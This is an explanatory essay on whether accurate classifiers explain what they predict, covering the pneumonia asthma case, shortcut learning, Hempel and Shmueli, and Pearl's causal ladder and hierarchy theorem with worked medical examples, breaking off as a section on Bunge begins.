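# Causal explanation and predictive performance in learned classifiers: Pearl, Bunge and the explanation of machine decisions

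## What a classifier learns, and the two things one may want explained

A classifier is a trained model that assigns a label, or a probability for each label, to an input. A hospital might enter the age, temperature and blood results of a patient with pneumonia and get back a probability that the patient will die. The label describes some state of affairs in the world, called the phenomenon. Engineers judge a classifier mainly by its predictive performance, which is how well its outputs match the true labels on cases outside its training data. Philosophers of science have long asked whether a model that predicts a phenomenon well also explains why it occurs, and machine learning has made this a practical question.

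### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a large project, across several institutions, on the use of machine learning in medicine. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one task was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.)

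Another method being tested was less accurate but produced rules that a person could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This pattern was present in the records, though it looks medically backwards. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk of dying below that of pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds, in lecture slides, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

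So the prediction was correct, since asthmatic patients did have a better chance than most under the care that hospitals then gave. Using the score to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because a hospital that sent low-risk patients home would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had made them low-risk. Caruana (2022) says that a model with this pattern is good for health insurers, who can take existing care as given, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

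The project never used the neural networks on patients. The researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had, though nobody had found it by inspecting the networks. They knew how to repair that fault, for instance by dropping asthma from the inputs, but they worried about faults they could not see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to score them as low-risk. The researchers settled for logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but represented it as a single negative weight that anyone could read and change.

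Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input feature (a measured property such as age or heart rate) and a few terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the terms add. Each term can be graphed, so a doctor can see what asthma contributes to the score. The model scored slightly better than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The authors suspect that these patients also received early and aggressive care, but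 leave the question for further investigation.

The graph showed the odd asthma pattern, but the reason for it came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. No learning method could have found that reason in the 46 input features, because none of them records whether a patient went to intensive care.

Monitoring the model in use would probably have exposed the asthma error, but only after deaths, since asthmatic patients sent home would have died more often than predicted. With some models, monitoring predictive performance would not reveal the harm at all. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients and reserves it for those with the longest expected survival. Its model predicts survival from tumour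 growth, and correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited, they die sooner, and the model separates the two groups even better. The paper proves that this can happen with a single yes-or-no feature and no unusual assumptions about the treatment.

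### How training works

Training starts from labelled examples: past patients, each with input features x and a label y, say 1 for died and 0 for survived. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which in a neural network start out more or less random. For each patient the formula yields a probability p of death, and a loss function turns the mismatch between p and the true label into a number. A common choice is −log p for a patient who died and −log(1 − p) for a survivor, which makes confident mistakes expensive. Gradient descent then lowers the average loss L step by step. It computes how L would change with each parameter, moves all the parameters θ a little way in the direction that reduces it, and repeats:

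θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the list of those rates of change and η sets the size of the step.

In a neural network the formula is a stack of layers. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, a three-layer network that predicts pupils' mathematics grades from other facts about them. (Its output is a grade instead of a label, but the training is of the same kind.)

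m(x) = σ₃(W₃σ₂(W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights W, adds another set of numbers b, and applies a fixed function σ, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Internal features form between the input and the output. These are patterns of activity that vary with some property of the input. Gradient descent produces them because they help lower the loss, without anyone designing them.

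The network had an average squared error of 8.9 on pupils outside the training data, against 16.0 for a straight-line model that used only the pupil's grade in Portuguese. But the straight-line model is easier to interpret, because its coefficient of 0.77 means that one more point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics. No single weight in the network can be interpreted this way, because whether a large weight raises or lowers the predicted grade depends on all the other weights.

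Testing on held-out cases guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients and were treated under the same habits of care, so the asthma pattern held for them too, and using it raised the test score.

The loss, for its part, rewards any property that goes with the label, for whatever reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the asthmatic patients in the training data died and 11% of the others. If a share q of a group dies and the model gives every member the probability p, the group's average loss is

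−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and this is smallest when p = q. Scoring the asthmatic patients at 0.11, like everyone else, costs about 0.221 per patient. Scoring them at 0.05 costs about 0.199. Gradient descent will favour the lower score, and it would do so equally if the deaths were rarer because of intensive care, some protective effect of asthma or a quirk of record-keeping.

A shortcut is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but has no stable connection with the phenomenon. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it as a property that, during training, carries information about the label that the rest of the input lacks, but carries none in use. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), shortcuts that correlated more closely with the label were easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a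 Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple learning problem, that a shortcut with the strongest possible correlation eventually suppresses the feature that determines the label.

Asthma fits these definitions awkwardly. It was causally connected to survival through intensive care, but that connection depended on what hospitals chose to do. If their policy had changed, asthma would still have helped predict who dies, but with the sign reversed. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists a causal definition, on which a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal. Asthma may not be a shortcut under that definition, even though it was dangerous for a classifier to rely on.

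### The model's output and the phenomenon

One may want to know why the model gave a patient a low score, which is a question about software, or why fewer asthmatic patients die, which is a question about patients and hospitals. For the 2015 model, the first question has a complete answer: the asthma term lowers the sum because asthmatic patients in the training data died less often. That answer includes nothing about intensive care, so a doctor could know it exactly and still send asthmatic patients home. Knowing about the hospital also doesn't tell us how a particular neural network reaches its scores, since it might use asthma, wheezing, or some mixture of features that nobody has named.

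Caruana and colleagues give a second example, from a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. The model gave one patient a probability of 0.93. The four largest contributions to that score all came from counts of earlier visits, including 40 inpatient visits in total and 19 in the past year. The contributions explain the score exactly but explain almost nothing about the illness, so Caruana and colleagues use the patient's prescriptions, an antibiotic and a heart drug, to guess at a stubborn infection and heart disease. They state that the model is not causal and that inferring the underlying reasons is a job for human experts.

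Freiesleben and colleagues call the two aims model audit and scientific inference, and complain that methods for interpreting models often confuse them. They think a suitable analysis of a model can tell scientists something about the phenomenon, but without further assumptions, it can only tell them about associations. Explaining the model itself can mean explaining one prediction or the whole function that the trained model computes, a distinction Páez draws in *Axe the X in XAI*.

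Both explanations are missing for AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind. It predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences far more successfully than decades of traditional modelling had. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), introducing a *Minds and Machines* special issue on prediction without explanation, point out that AlphaFold2 does not explain how proteins fold and that its own workings also need explaining. They allow that its internal activity may contain some image of the folding mechanism.

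### Explanation and prediction before machine learning

The idea that a good prediction is already an explanation, or nearly one, has a respectable history. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) holds that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and statements of the particular conditions. For example, when a mercury thermometer is put into hot water, the column first drops and then rises. The laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the glass, the mercury and the water entail this, because the glass warms and widens first and the mercury then expands by more. Explanation and prediction have the same logical form. The deduction is an explanation if someone makes it after the event and a prediction if they make it beforehand, a difference the paper describes as "of a pragmatic character".

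The best-known objection concerns a flagpole, an example that Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, credits to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h, with the sun at an angle α above the horizon, casts a shadow of length s = h / tan α. Anyone who knows h and α can deduce s, and this seems to explain the shadow. But the equation also gives h = s · tan α. Deducing the height from the shadow meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions just as well, but hardly anyone would accept that the pole is ten metres tall because its shadow has a certain length. Salmon traces the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Similarly, a sharp fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm without explaining it, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. A classifier given barometer readings could forecast storms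 very well.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he now conceded that the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, was open to question. His example was Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. They are a good basis for predicting the fever, but one would not say that the patient has a fever because of them. Hempel suggested that this reluctance might only reflect doubt about whether the spots are always followed by measles. He also distinguished asking why something happened from asking why one should believe that it did. A reliable classifier gives good reason to believe that something is the case, which is perhaps why people so easily assume that it also explains why.

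Statisticians have also confused explanation with prediction. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as the use of a model or algorithm to predict new observations. In explanatory modelling, a theory holds that one thing causes another through some function F, and the researcher tests existing hypotheses with a statistical function f built to match F as closely as possible. In predictive modelling, f is only a tool for predicting new observations, so it may be built directly from the data and need only capture association.

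The two aims can pull apart even when the causal theory is true. For squared error, the expected error on a new case is

Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

that is, the noise in the outcome itself, the error from using the wrong kind of function, and the error from estimating the function on a limited sample. Explanatory modelling concentrates on keeping the bias small. Predictive modelling minimises bias and estimation variance together, so a model that omits a real but weak cause can predict better than the correct one. Shmueli does not rank prediction below explanation, and argues that predictive models can suggest new causal hypotheses and show how far a theory falls short of what is predictable. She also observes that social scientists who test causal theories mostly rely on models of association themselves. The causal content comes from the theory they bring to the data.

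Judea Pearl and Mario Bunge give different accounts of that causal content. Pearl, a computer scientist, treats causal claims as claims about what would happen under an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. He argues that associations alone cannot settle such claims, so the pneumonia records could not settle what would happen to asthmatic patients if hospitals sent them home. Bunge, a physicist and philosopher, held that a cause produces its effect, and that explaining the effect means showing the mechanism, the process in a concrete system that brings it about. On his view, even a correct forecast of those patients' deaths would leave the deaths unexplained until someone described what happens in an asthmatic lung during pneumonia and how treatment alters it.

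## Pearl: causal questions cannot be answered from associations alone

Judea Pearl first became known for Bayesian networks, diagrams that let a computer reason with the probabilities of many variables without going through every combination of their values. NetEase's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026) recounts that he believed for a time that probability was enough to describe how people reason. He gave up this view because probabilities describe which things tend to occur together, but not which causes which. For example, a barometer's reading is correlated with the weather, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. This cannot be worked out from the joint probabilities of readings and storms alone.

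### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Ordinary equations have no direction. Anyone can rearrange F = ma into m = F/a, just as one can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow. Pearl therefore writes a causal claim as an assignment, like a line of a computer program that computes a value and stores it in a variable:

vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the value of one variable, paᵢ is the values of its direct causes (its "parents"), and uᵢ is the background influences that the model does not describe further. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as a set V of variables with one such function for each, a set U of background variables, and a probability distribution P(U) over them. They consider only models without loops, in which no variable causes itself through a chain of others.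 Given the values of U, the functions determine the values of all the variables in V, so all the randomness in the model comes from U. Pearl calls each function a mechanism, though it may be only a rule for computing one number from others.

A causal diagram has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. In *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, Pearl told the physicist Sean Carroll that to decide where the arrows go, you only need to ask which variable "listens to" which. The barometer listens to the atmospheric pressure, and the rooster to the glow in the sky. Pearl said in the same interview that he wants to capture how people think, not how nature is built, since the equations of physics contain no causes and effects. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same mathematics but treat the model more as a description of reality, in which the functions are the unobserved processes that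 generate the data.

An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and P(U) unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in this altered model. Pearl's example for Carroll was a garden sprinkler on an automatic controller that follows the seasons. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that it is probably summer, but someone who switches it on by hand can infer nothing about the season, because the sprinkler no longer depends on it. On the diagram, the intervention removes every arrow pointing into the sprinkler and keeps those pointing out of it, so the grass still gets wet.

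This definition assumes that one can replace a single function without changing the others, which is sometimes false in practice. For example, a hospital that sent every pneumonia patient to intensive care might run short of nurses, and that would change the care patients receive there.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie call the ladder of causation. The lowest level is association, P(y | x), such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)), such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in the same case had something been different. For example, if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away anyway? This is written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the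 outcome would have been y under x in a case where x′ and y′ actually occurred. No experiment can settle such a question directly, because nobody can both take the aspirin and not take it on the same occasion.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a small medical model in which questions at the three levels have very different answers. A quarter of the patients with a disease have a natural resistance to it. Of these, 95% have hypertension, and no other patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

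In the records of such a clinic, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only the resistant quarter would survive, whereas 40% would survive if no one received it. So P(survival | drug) is far above P(survival | no drug), while P(survival | do(drug)) is 15 percentage points below P(survival | do(no drug)).

At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the clinic's untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died on it. The doctors were choosing well whom to treat, even though the drug would be disastrous as a general policy. A classifier trained on these records to predict survival would correctly associate the drug with survival, but prescribing the drug more widely on that basis would cause deaths.

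### The adjustment formula

Observational records can sometimes answer a question about an intervention. Suppose that a recorded variable Z accounts for all the association between X and Y that does not come from X's effect on Y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability is almost the same sum:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The difference is in how the values of Z are weighted. Seeing x changes how likely each value of Z is, whereas setting x does not, because the intervention cuts the link from Z to X. In the drug example, let Z be hypertension. All treated patients with hypertension survive, but only 1.6% of treated patients without it do. Patients with hypertension make up 74% of those who took the drug, and weighting by that share gives the 74% survival rate in the records. But they make up only 24% of all patients, and weighting by that share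 gives 25%, the correct survival rate if everyone were given the drug.

The formula assumes that Z blocks every "back-door" path, meaning every route in the diagram that connects X and Y through an arrow into X. It also assumes that Z is not an effect of X, and that each group Z defines contains both treated and untreated patients, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. In the drug example, resistance affects survival but is not recorded. Adjusting for hypertension is still enough, because resistance influences the doctors only through hypertension. If the doctors could also sense resistance in some other way, the formula would give a wrong number, and nothing in the records would show it. A diagram in which Z affects X and Y, and X affects Y, is compatible with every possible joint distribution of the three, so data on these variables alone could not refute it.

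For other diagrams, Pearl developed the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning expressions that contain do(x) into expressions that do not. If the rules cannot do this for a given diagram, the available probabilities do not determine the effect. The pneumonia records lack more basic information, since they do not show who received intensive care.

So the diagram has to come from somewhere else. Pearl told Carroll that it is a matter of judgement, based on a long history of experience. He uses the dispute over smoking and cancer to show how people can argue about such judgements. The statistician Ronald Fisher held that a gene might cause both the craving for nicotine and the cancer, and no survey could rule this out. But to account for the data, the gene would have had to make people about eight times more likely to smoke, which nobody found plausible. Outside Pearl's school, *Causal Inference*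 (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) also begins from the statement that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result about how far the lower levels determine the higher ones. Write L₁(M) for all the associational probabilities that a model M implies, L₂(M) for its interventional probabilities and L₃(M) for its counterfactual ones. Let M* be the true model. Level j "collapses" to a lower level i if, for every model M over the same variables,

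Lᵢ(M) = Lᵢ(M*) implies Lⱼ(M) = Lⱼ(M*)

A collapse occurs when perfect knowledge of the lower level would leave only one possible answer to each question at the higher level. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the set of models M* for which any such collapse occurs has measure zero. If the true model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of a collapse would be 0.

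The word "almost" in informal statements of the theorem is needed only for the step from doing to imagining. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because every model has a rival with the same associations and different effects. If two variables in the true model depend on each other, one can build the rival by letting a single hidden variable determine all the recorded variables, so that none of them affects any other. If all the variables are independent, one can build it by adding an effect that doesn't change the associations.

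The second, more surprising construction uses two fair coin flips, U₁ and U₂, each 0 or 1. In one model, treatment X equals U₁ and recovery Y equals U₂, so treatment has no effect. In the other, patients get the treatment exactly when their coins match, and recovery equals U₁, except that treatment would also cure patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, who never receive it because their coins don't match. In both models, all four combinations of treatment and recovery have probability 1/4, so the two are not associated in the records. But giving everyone the treatment would leave the recovery rate at 1/2 in the first model and raise it to 3/4 in the second.

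Experiments can sometimes settle counterfactual questions. If X is a coin flip and Y always equals X, experiments would show that setting X fixes Y without exception, so every counterfactual about the two has a definite answer.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns only data with no assumptions added, so it does not rule out causal inference in general. With a causal diagram, researchers can use the adjustment formula to answer second-level questions from first-level data. Some methods also recover parts of the diagram from observational data by assuming "faithfulness", meaning that variables are independent only when the diagram makes them so and never because effects exactly cancel. That assumption would exclude the second coin model.

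*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that the hierarchy theorem still holds for neural networks, even though a large enough network can approximate any function. The paper defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which every function is a neural network and every background variable is a random number between 0 and 1. It proves that for any structural causal model there is a neural one that matches it at all three levels. Training on observational data finds a network that matches the first level, but many networks do so, and they give different predictions about interventions. More observational data or a larger network cannot help, because these networks already fit the observational data.

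Their remedy is to build a causal diagram into the network by restricting which variables feed into which. Their algorithm checks whether the diagram and the data together determine a given effect and, if so, estimates it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the limit to models whose variables summarise finer ones, as "opacity" summarises many pixels. An ordinary classifier represents only the probability of the label given the input features, which is less than any of these models represents.

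### One classifier, two hospitals

An invented example shows what this means for a classifier that reads chest films. Half the patients have a disease D. Sick patients go to hospital A with probability 0.9 and healthy ones with probability 0.1; the rest go to hospital B. Every film from hospital A carries a printed mark M. An opacity O, a pale patch on the lung, appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, whichever hospital they go to. As a structural causal model:

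D ← U_D

H ← f_H(D, U_H)

M ← 1 if H = A, otherwise 0

O ← f_O(D, U_O)

where H is the hospital and the four background influences are independent of each other (the mark needs none). Out of 100 patients, the films divide like this:

| Film shows | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and opacity | 36 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Mark only | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Opacity only | 4 | 9 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 1 | 36 | 0.03 |

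A classifier that uses only the mark is right for 90 patients, and one that uses only the opacity is right for 80. The best classifier that uses both is also right for 90. It always follows the mark, because more than half of the patients are sick in both rows with a mark and fewer than half in both rows without one. The opacity changes its predicted probability but never its label, so measuring accuracy would not show that the opacity adds any information.

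Observing the mark on a film and putting it there give different probabilities of disease. Of the 50 patients whose films have the mark, 45 are sick, so P(D | M = 1) = 0.9. To compute P(D | do(M = 1)), we replace the third line of the model with M ← 1, which represents stamping the mark on every film. This does not change the line for D, so half the patients are still sick and P(D | do(M = 1)) = 0.5. For the opacity, P(D | O = 1) is 40/50 = 0.8, but producing a pale patch by other means, such as a smear on the film, does not give anyone the disease, so P(D | do(O = 1)) is also 0.5.

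The two features perform differently when the classifier is used in a new region. Suppose that region assigns patients to the hospitals at random. This is a distribution shift, a difference between training and use conditions, and it replaces only the function for H. The mark is now unrelated to the disease, so its accuracy, and that of the classifier that follows it, falls to 0.5. The classifier still gives a film with an opacity and no mark a 0.31 probability of disease, although the true probability is now 0.8. A classifier using the opacity alone would still be right 80% of the time.

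Neither the opacity nor the mark causes the disease. Both are effects of it, the opacity through what happens in the lung and the mark through how doctors refer patients. Referrals were different in the new region, but the disease affected the lung in the same way, so only the opacity remained a stable feature. A feature can therefore be stable without being a cause. Its stability depends on which functions stay the same when the setting changes.

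Next, suppose the hospital is to blame. Patients choose between the hospitals at random while healthy, and hospital A has a contaminated water supply that gives 90% of its patients the disease. Hospital B gives it to 10%. The first two lines of the model become

H ← U_H

D ← f_D(H, U_D)

and the others stay the same. Half the patients still go to each hospital, 90% of those at A are still sick, and the opacity still depends only on the disease. Every number in the table is the same. A classifier trained on these films would have the same parameters, the same internal features and the same predictive performance as before, given the same training films and the same random starting point. But sending a patient to hospital A now makes a great difference. P(D | do(H = A)) was 0.5 when the hospital merely received the sick, and it is now 0.9.

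Methods that infer causal diagrams from data do not help here. They would find that the mark and the opacity are independent among the sick and among the healthy, and would place the disease between them in the diagram. That placement is equally consistent with an arrow from the disease to the hospital and with an arrow from the hospital to the disease.

Knowing whether the illness or the hospital stay came first would distinguish these two stories, but knowing the order of events is not enough in general. Suppose half the patients live near an old factory, go to hospital A for routine checks, and later fall ill with probability 0.9 because of the factory. The other half live elsewhere, go to hospital B, and fall ill with probability 0.1. The hospital visit now comes before the disease and the table is the same, but sending everyone to hospital A would still leave half of them sick. *A Topological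 Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that the hierarchy theorem holds even when one knows the time order of all the variables.

An experiment could show which explanation is right. If researchers randomly assigned patients to hospitals and 90% of those sent to A fell ill, they would know that the hospital was responsible on average. They would still not know for certain whether a particular patient who fell ill at A would have stayed well at hospital B.

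Suppose that, of 100 patients, 90 would fall ill at hospital A and 10 would fall ill at hospital B. At one extreme, the 10 are all among the 90, so they would fall ill at either hospital. Then 80 of the 90 would have been healthy at B, a share of about 0.89. At the other extreme, the 10 are exactly the patients who would stay healthy at A. Then all 90 would have been healthy at B, and the share is 1. The experiment has the same result in both cases, because each patient goes to only one hospital. So the probability that a sick patient at A would have been healthy at B lies between about 0.89 and 1, and only a further assumption can narrow this range. For example, the probability is about 0.89 if hospital A never protects anyone from an illness they would have had at B.

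That range may be precise enough for some purposes. Pearl told Carroll that courts that ask whether a victim would be alive "but for" the defendant's action require a probability above 50%, and the whole range is above that. In the story where hospital A only receives the sick, the same probability is 0.

Combining experiments with records can also support conclusions that neither supports alone. In *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) combine trials that report only the average difference between two treatments with records that happen to have the same proportions as the hospital example. Suppose a trial finds no average difference between the hospitals in that example. Then the share of patients who would fall ill only at A must equal the share who would fall ill only at B, but the trial alone allows each share to be anything from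 0% to 50%. Anyone who would fall ill only at B must appear in the records as either healthy at A or sick at B, and those two groups make up 10% of all patients. Since the two shares are equal, neither can exceed 10%.

The classifier is much easier to study than the disease. Its parameters can be read, and anyone can stamp the mark on a healthy patient's film and watch the label change to "sick", or remove the mark and watch it change back. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that when the functions are known, one can compute the answer to any causal question. The mark is thus a full counterfactual answer to the question "why did the model call this patient sick?" That answer is the same whether hospital A infected the patient or merely admitted them, so it cannot explain why the patient is ill.

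### What Pearl concludes about machine learning

In a 2019 article, according to NetEase, Pearl placed most machine learning on the first level of the ladder. He connected this with familiar complaints that models fail when conditions change and cannot explain their recommendations. In his view, fixing either fault requires a causal model. The hospital example shows why this is so for failure under changed conditions. A drop in accuracy shows that something has changed, but many different changes could produce the same drop. Someone who knows the diagram, and knows that only the referrals are different, can discard the mark and keep the opacity before seeing any labels from the new region.

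Pearl wrote that the theoretical limits of learning without a causal model do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions and counterfactuals play a secondary part. A classifier that reads medical images in hospitals like those that supplied its training data performs such a task. His criticism applies when someone uses the classifier's output to choose a treatment, uses the classifier in a different kind of hospital, or treats its internal workings as an account of the disease.

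In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) uses this point to criticize a whole philosophy. He contrasts "data fitting", which reflects the belief that the secret of rational decisions lies in the data, with "data interpreting", which uses data to help work out the processes that generated them. He is responding to the argument that all human knowledge ultimately came from experience, through either the senses or evolution, so a machine with enough data should be able to acquire it too.

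Pearl accepts that this may be a valid model of evolution but calls it a bad strategy for research. He gives three reasons. First, evolution is slow and most mutations are useless, whereas in the Covid-19 pandemic people had to make quick decisions from sparse and unreliable data, and could do so only with prior models of how epidemics spread. Second, a machine must store what it learns in some representation, and only some representations allow it to work out the results of actions. Third, people are the final users of what machines infer, and they organise their knowledge by cause and effect, so machines must present their conclusions in those terms.

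These arguments are weaker than the theorem. The first is about practical limits on computation and data, which change as computers and datasets grow. Pearl's own remarks to Carroll suggest a different flaw in the appeal to evolution. He described babies as restless until they find out why one toy makes a noise and another does not. Babies, like animals, act on their surroundings and see the results, so the history of human knowledge is not an example of learning causes from passive observation.

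The argument about explanation shows that users want causal language, but causal language is easy to supply. "The model labelled this film sick because of the mark" is a true causal statement about the classifier. A reader could easily mistake it for a statement about the patient, but a causal claim about the patient requires knowledge that the table of films does not contain. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú disputes Pearl's view of what machines need, and his reasons are part of the case for prediction.

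Pearl proposes a hybrid that keeps data fitting, in which a causal model determines what to estimate and methods such as deep learning do the estimating. In the adjustment formula, for example, the sum comes from the causal diagram, and a neural network could learn the term P(y | x, z) from records with many variables. Pearl and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, discussed by email whether causal modelling or data fitting should be the framework for the other. Pearl thinks that even the search for causal structure should start from what is known about causal inference, because it is probably impossible to find such structure without knowing what to look for.

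### Models that learn from experiments or from text

Machines need not learn from passive observation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards that follow. Its data are about interventions, and Bareinboim and colleagues list it under level two. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview published in the statistical magazine Amstat News, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether reinforcement learning gets a machine to level two. Pearl put it at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move gives better chances than another, but it can infer nothing about a third move it has not tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has tried only separately.

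Chess is a poor example, because a program that contains the rules can work out the position after any legal move, tried or not. But the rules are in effect a causal model of the game, so the example still supports his wider claim. Medicine is a clearer example of the point about combinations. Trials of two drugs given separately do not determine what happens to a patient who takes both, unless one assumes something about how the drugs interact. Experiments do not normally settle questions at the third level either. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* proves that, except in a negligible set of models, experimental data do not fully determine the usual "probabilities of causation". The question about the patient at hospital A is about one of these probabilities.

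Language models led Pearl to qualify his position. He told Mackenzie that he had to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal queries, because he had not considered that the data might be text containing causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" for such data. He had tried ChatGPT on a firing squad puzzle in which a captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire, ChatGPT answered correctly, after some prompting, that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway, and it identified this as overdetermination.

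This is less of a retreat than it sounds, because the theorem is about what follows from associations among the variables themselves. A sentence such as "the asthmatic patients survived because they received intensive care" makes a causal claim that goes beyond the association between asthma and survival, and somebody reached it with knowledge from outside the records. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, one commenter similarly observed that Pearl had reinterpreted how machine learning fits his framework without changing the framework itself.

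Pearl added in 2023 that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need new prompting for a problem with the same structure on another subject, such as inoculations. That was an empirical judgement about an early chatbot, and it does not follow from the theorem. A network trained on text could acquire a general method of causal reasoning if that helped it predict the text, so newer models need to be tested separately. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found serious failures. For example, Qwen's confidence was above 95%, but only 32.8% of its answers were right. The paper attributes such failures to a lack of structured causal representation rather than a shortage of causal examples in training. But wrong answers are only indirect evidence of how a model represents causes, and the models tested are no longer the strongest.

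Pearl's remarks in 2026 are consistent with what he said in 2023. In the Making Sense podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he said that language models summarise models of the world that people have written down, rather than discovering them from data. He gave the example of hospital data about the effects of treatments. Language models mostly receive interpretations of such data by doctors, who already understand something of the disease. If they were given the raw data instead, he said, they would again face the barrier that causation cannot be derived from correlation.

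Pearl drew the broader conclusion from this that more data and computing power will not by themselves lead to human-level general intelligence. In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said he was sceptical about whether the technique behind language models will achieve that goal, but not about the goal itself. The theorem does not support so broad a prediction. It limits what a system can conclude from given data without further assumptions, but a system that reads scientists' writing or runs its own experiments has more information to use. NetEase reports that Pearl would combine language models with causal models so that they could reason about interventions and counterfactuals. Wu and Yu (2025) likewise conclude that giving machines a causal inference engine is not an obsolete idea.

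The classifier in the hospital example does not benefit from this, because its training data consist of films and labels. A language model given the same table could list possible reasons why a hospital's mark is associated with a disease, because people have written about referral habits and hospital-acquired infections. To find out which reason applied in hospital A, it would need the dates of the infections, a test of the water, or a trial.

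## Bunge: to explain is to show the mechanism that produces the effect

Randomly assigning patients to the two hospitals could show that hospital A makes people ill. On Mario Bunge's view, the illness would still be unexplained, because nobody would know what is in the water or what it does to the people who drink it. Bunge (1919–2020) took his doctorate in physics in Argentina and taught philosophy at McGill University in Montreal from 1966. When his book *Causality* came out in 1959, the logical empiricists, a leading school in the philosophy of science, agreed with David Hume that causation is only regular succession. Bunge argued that science also needs the idea that one event produces another.

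### The causal principle

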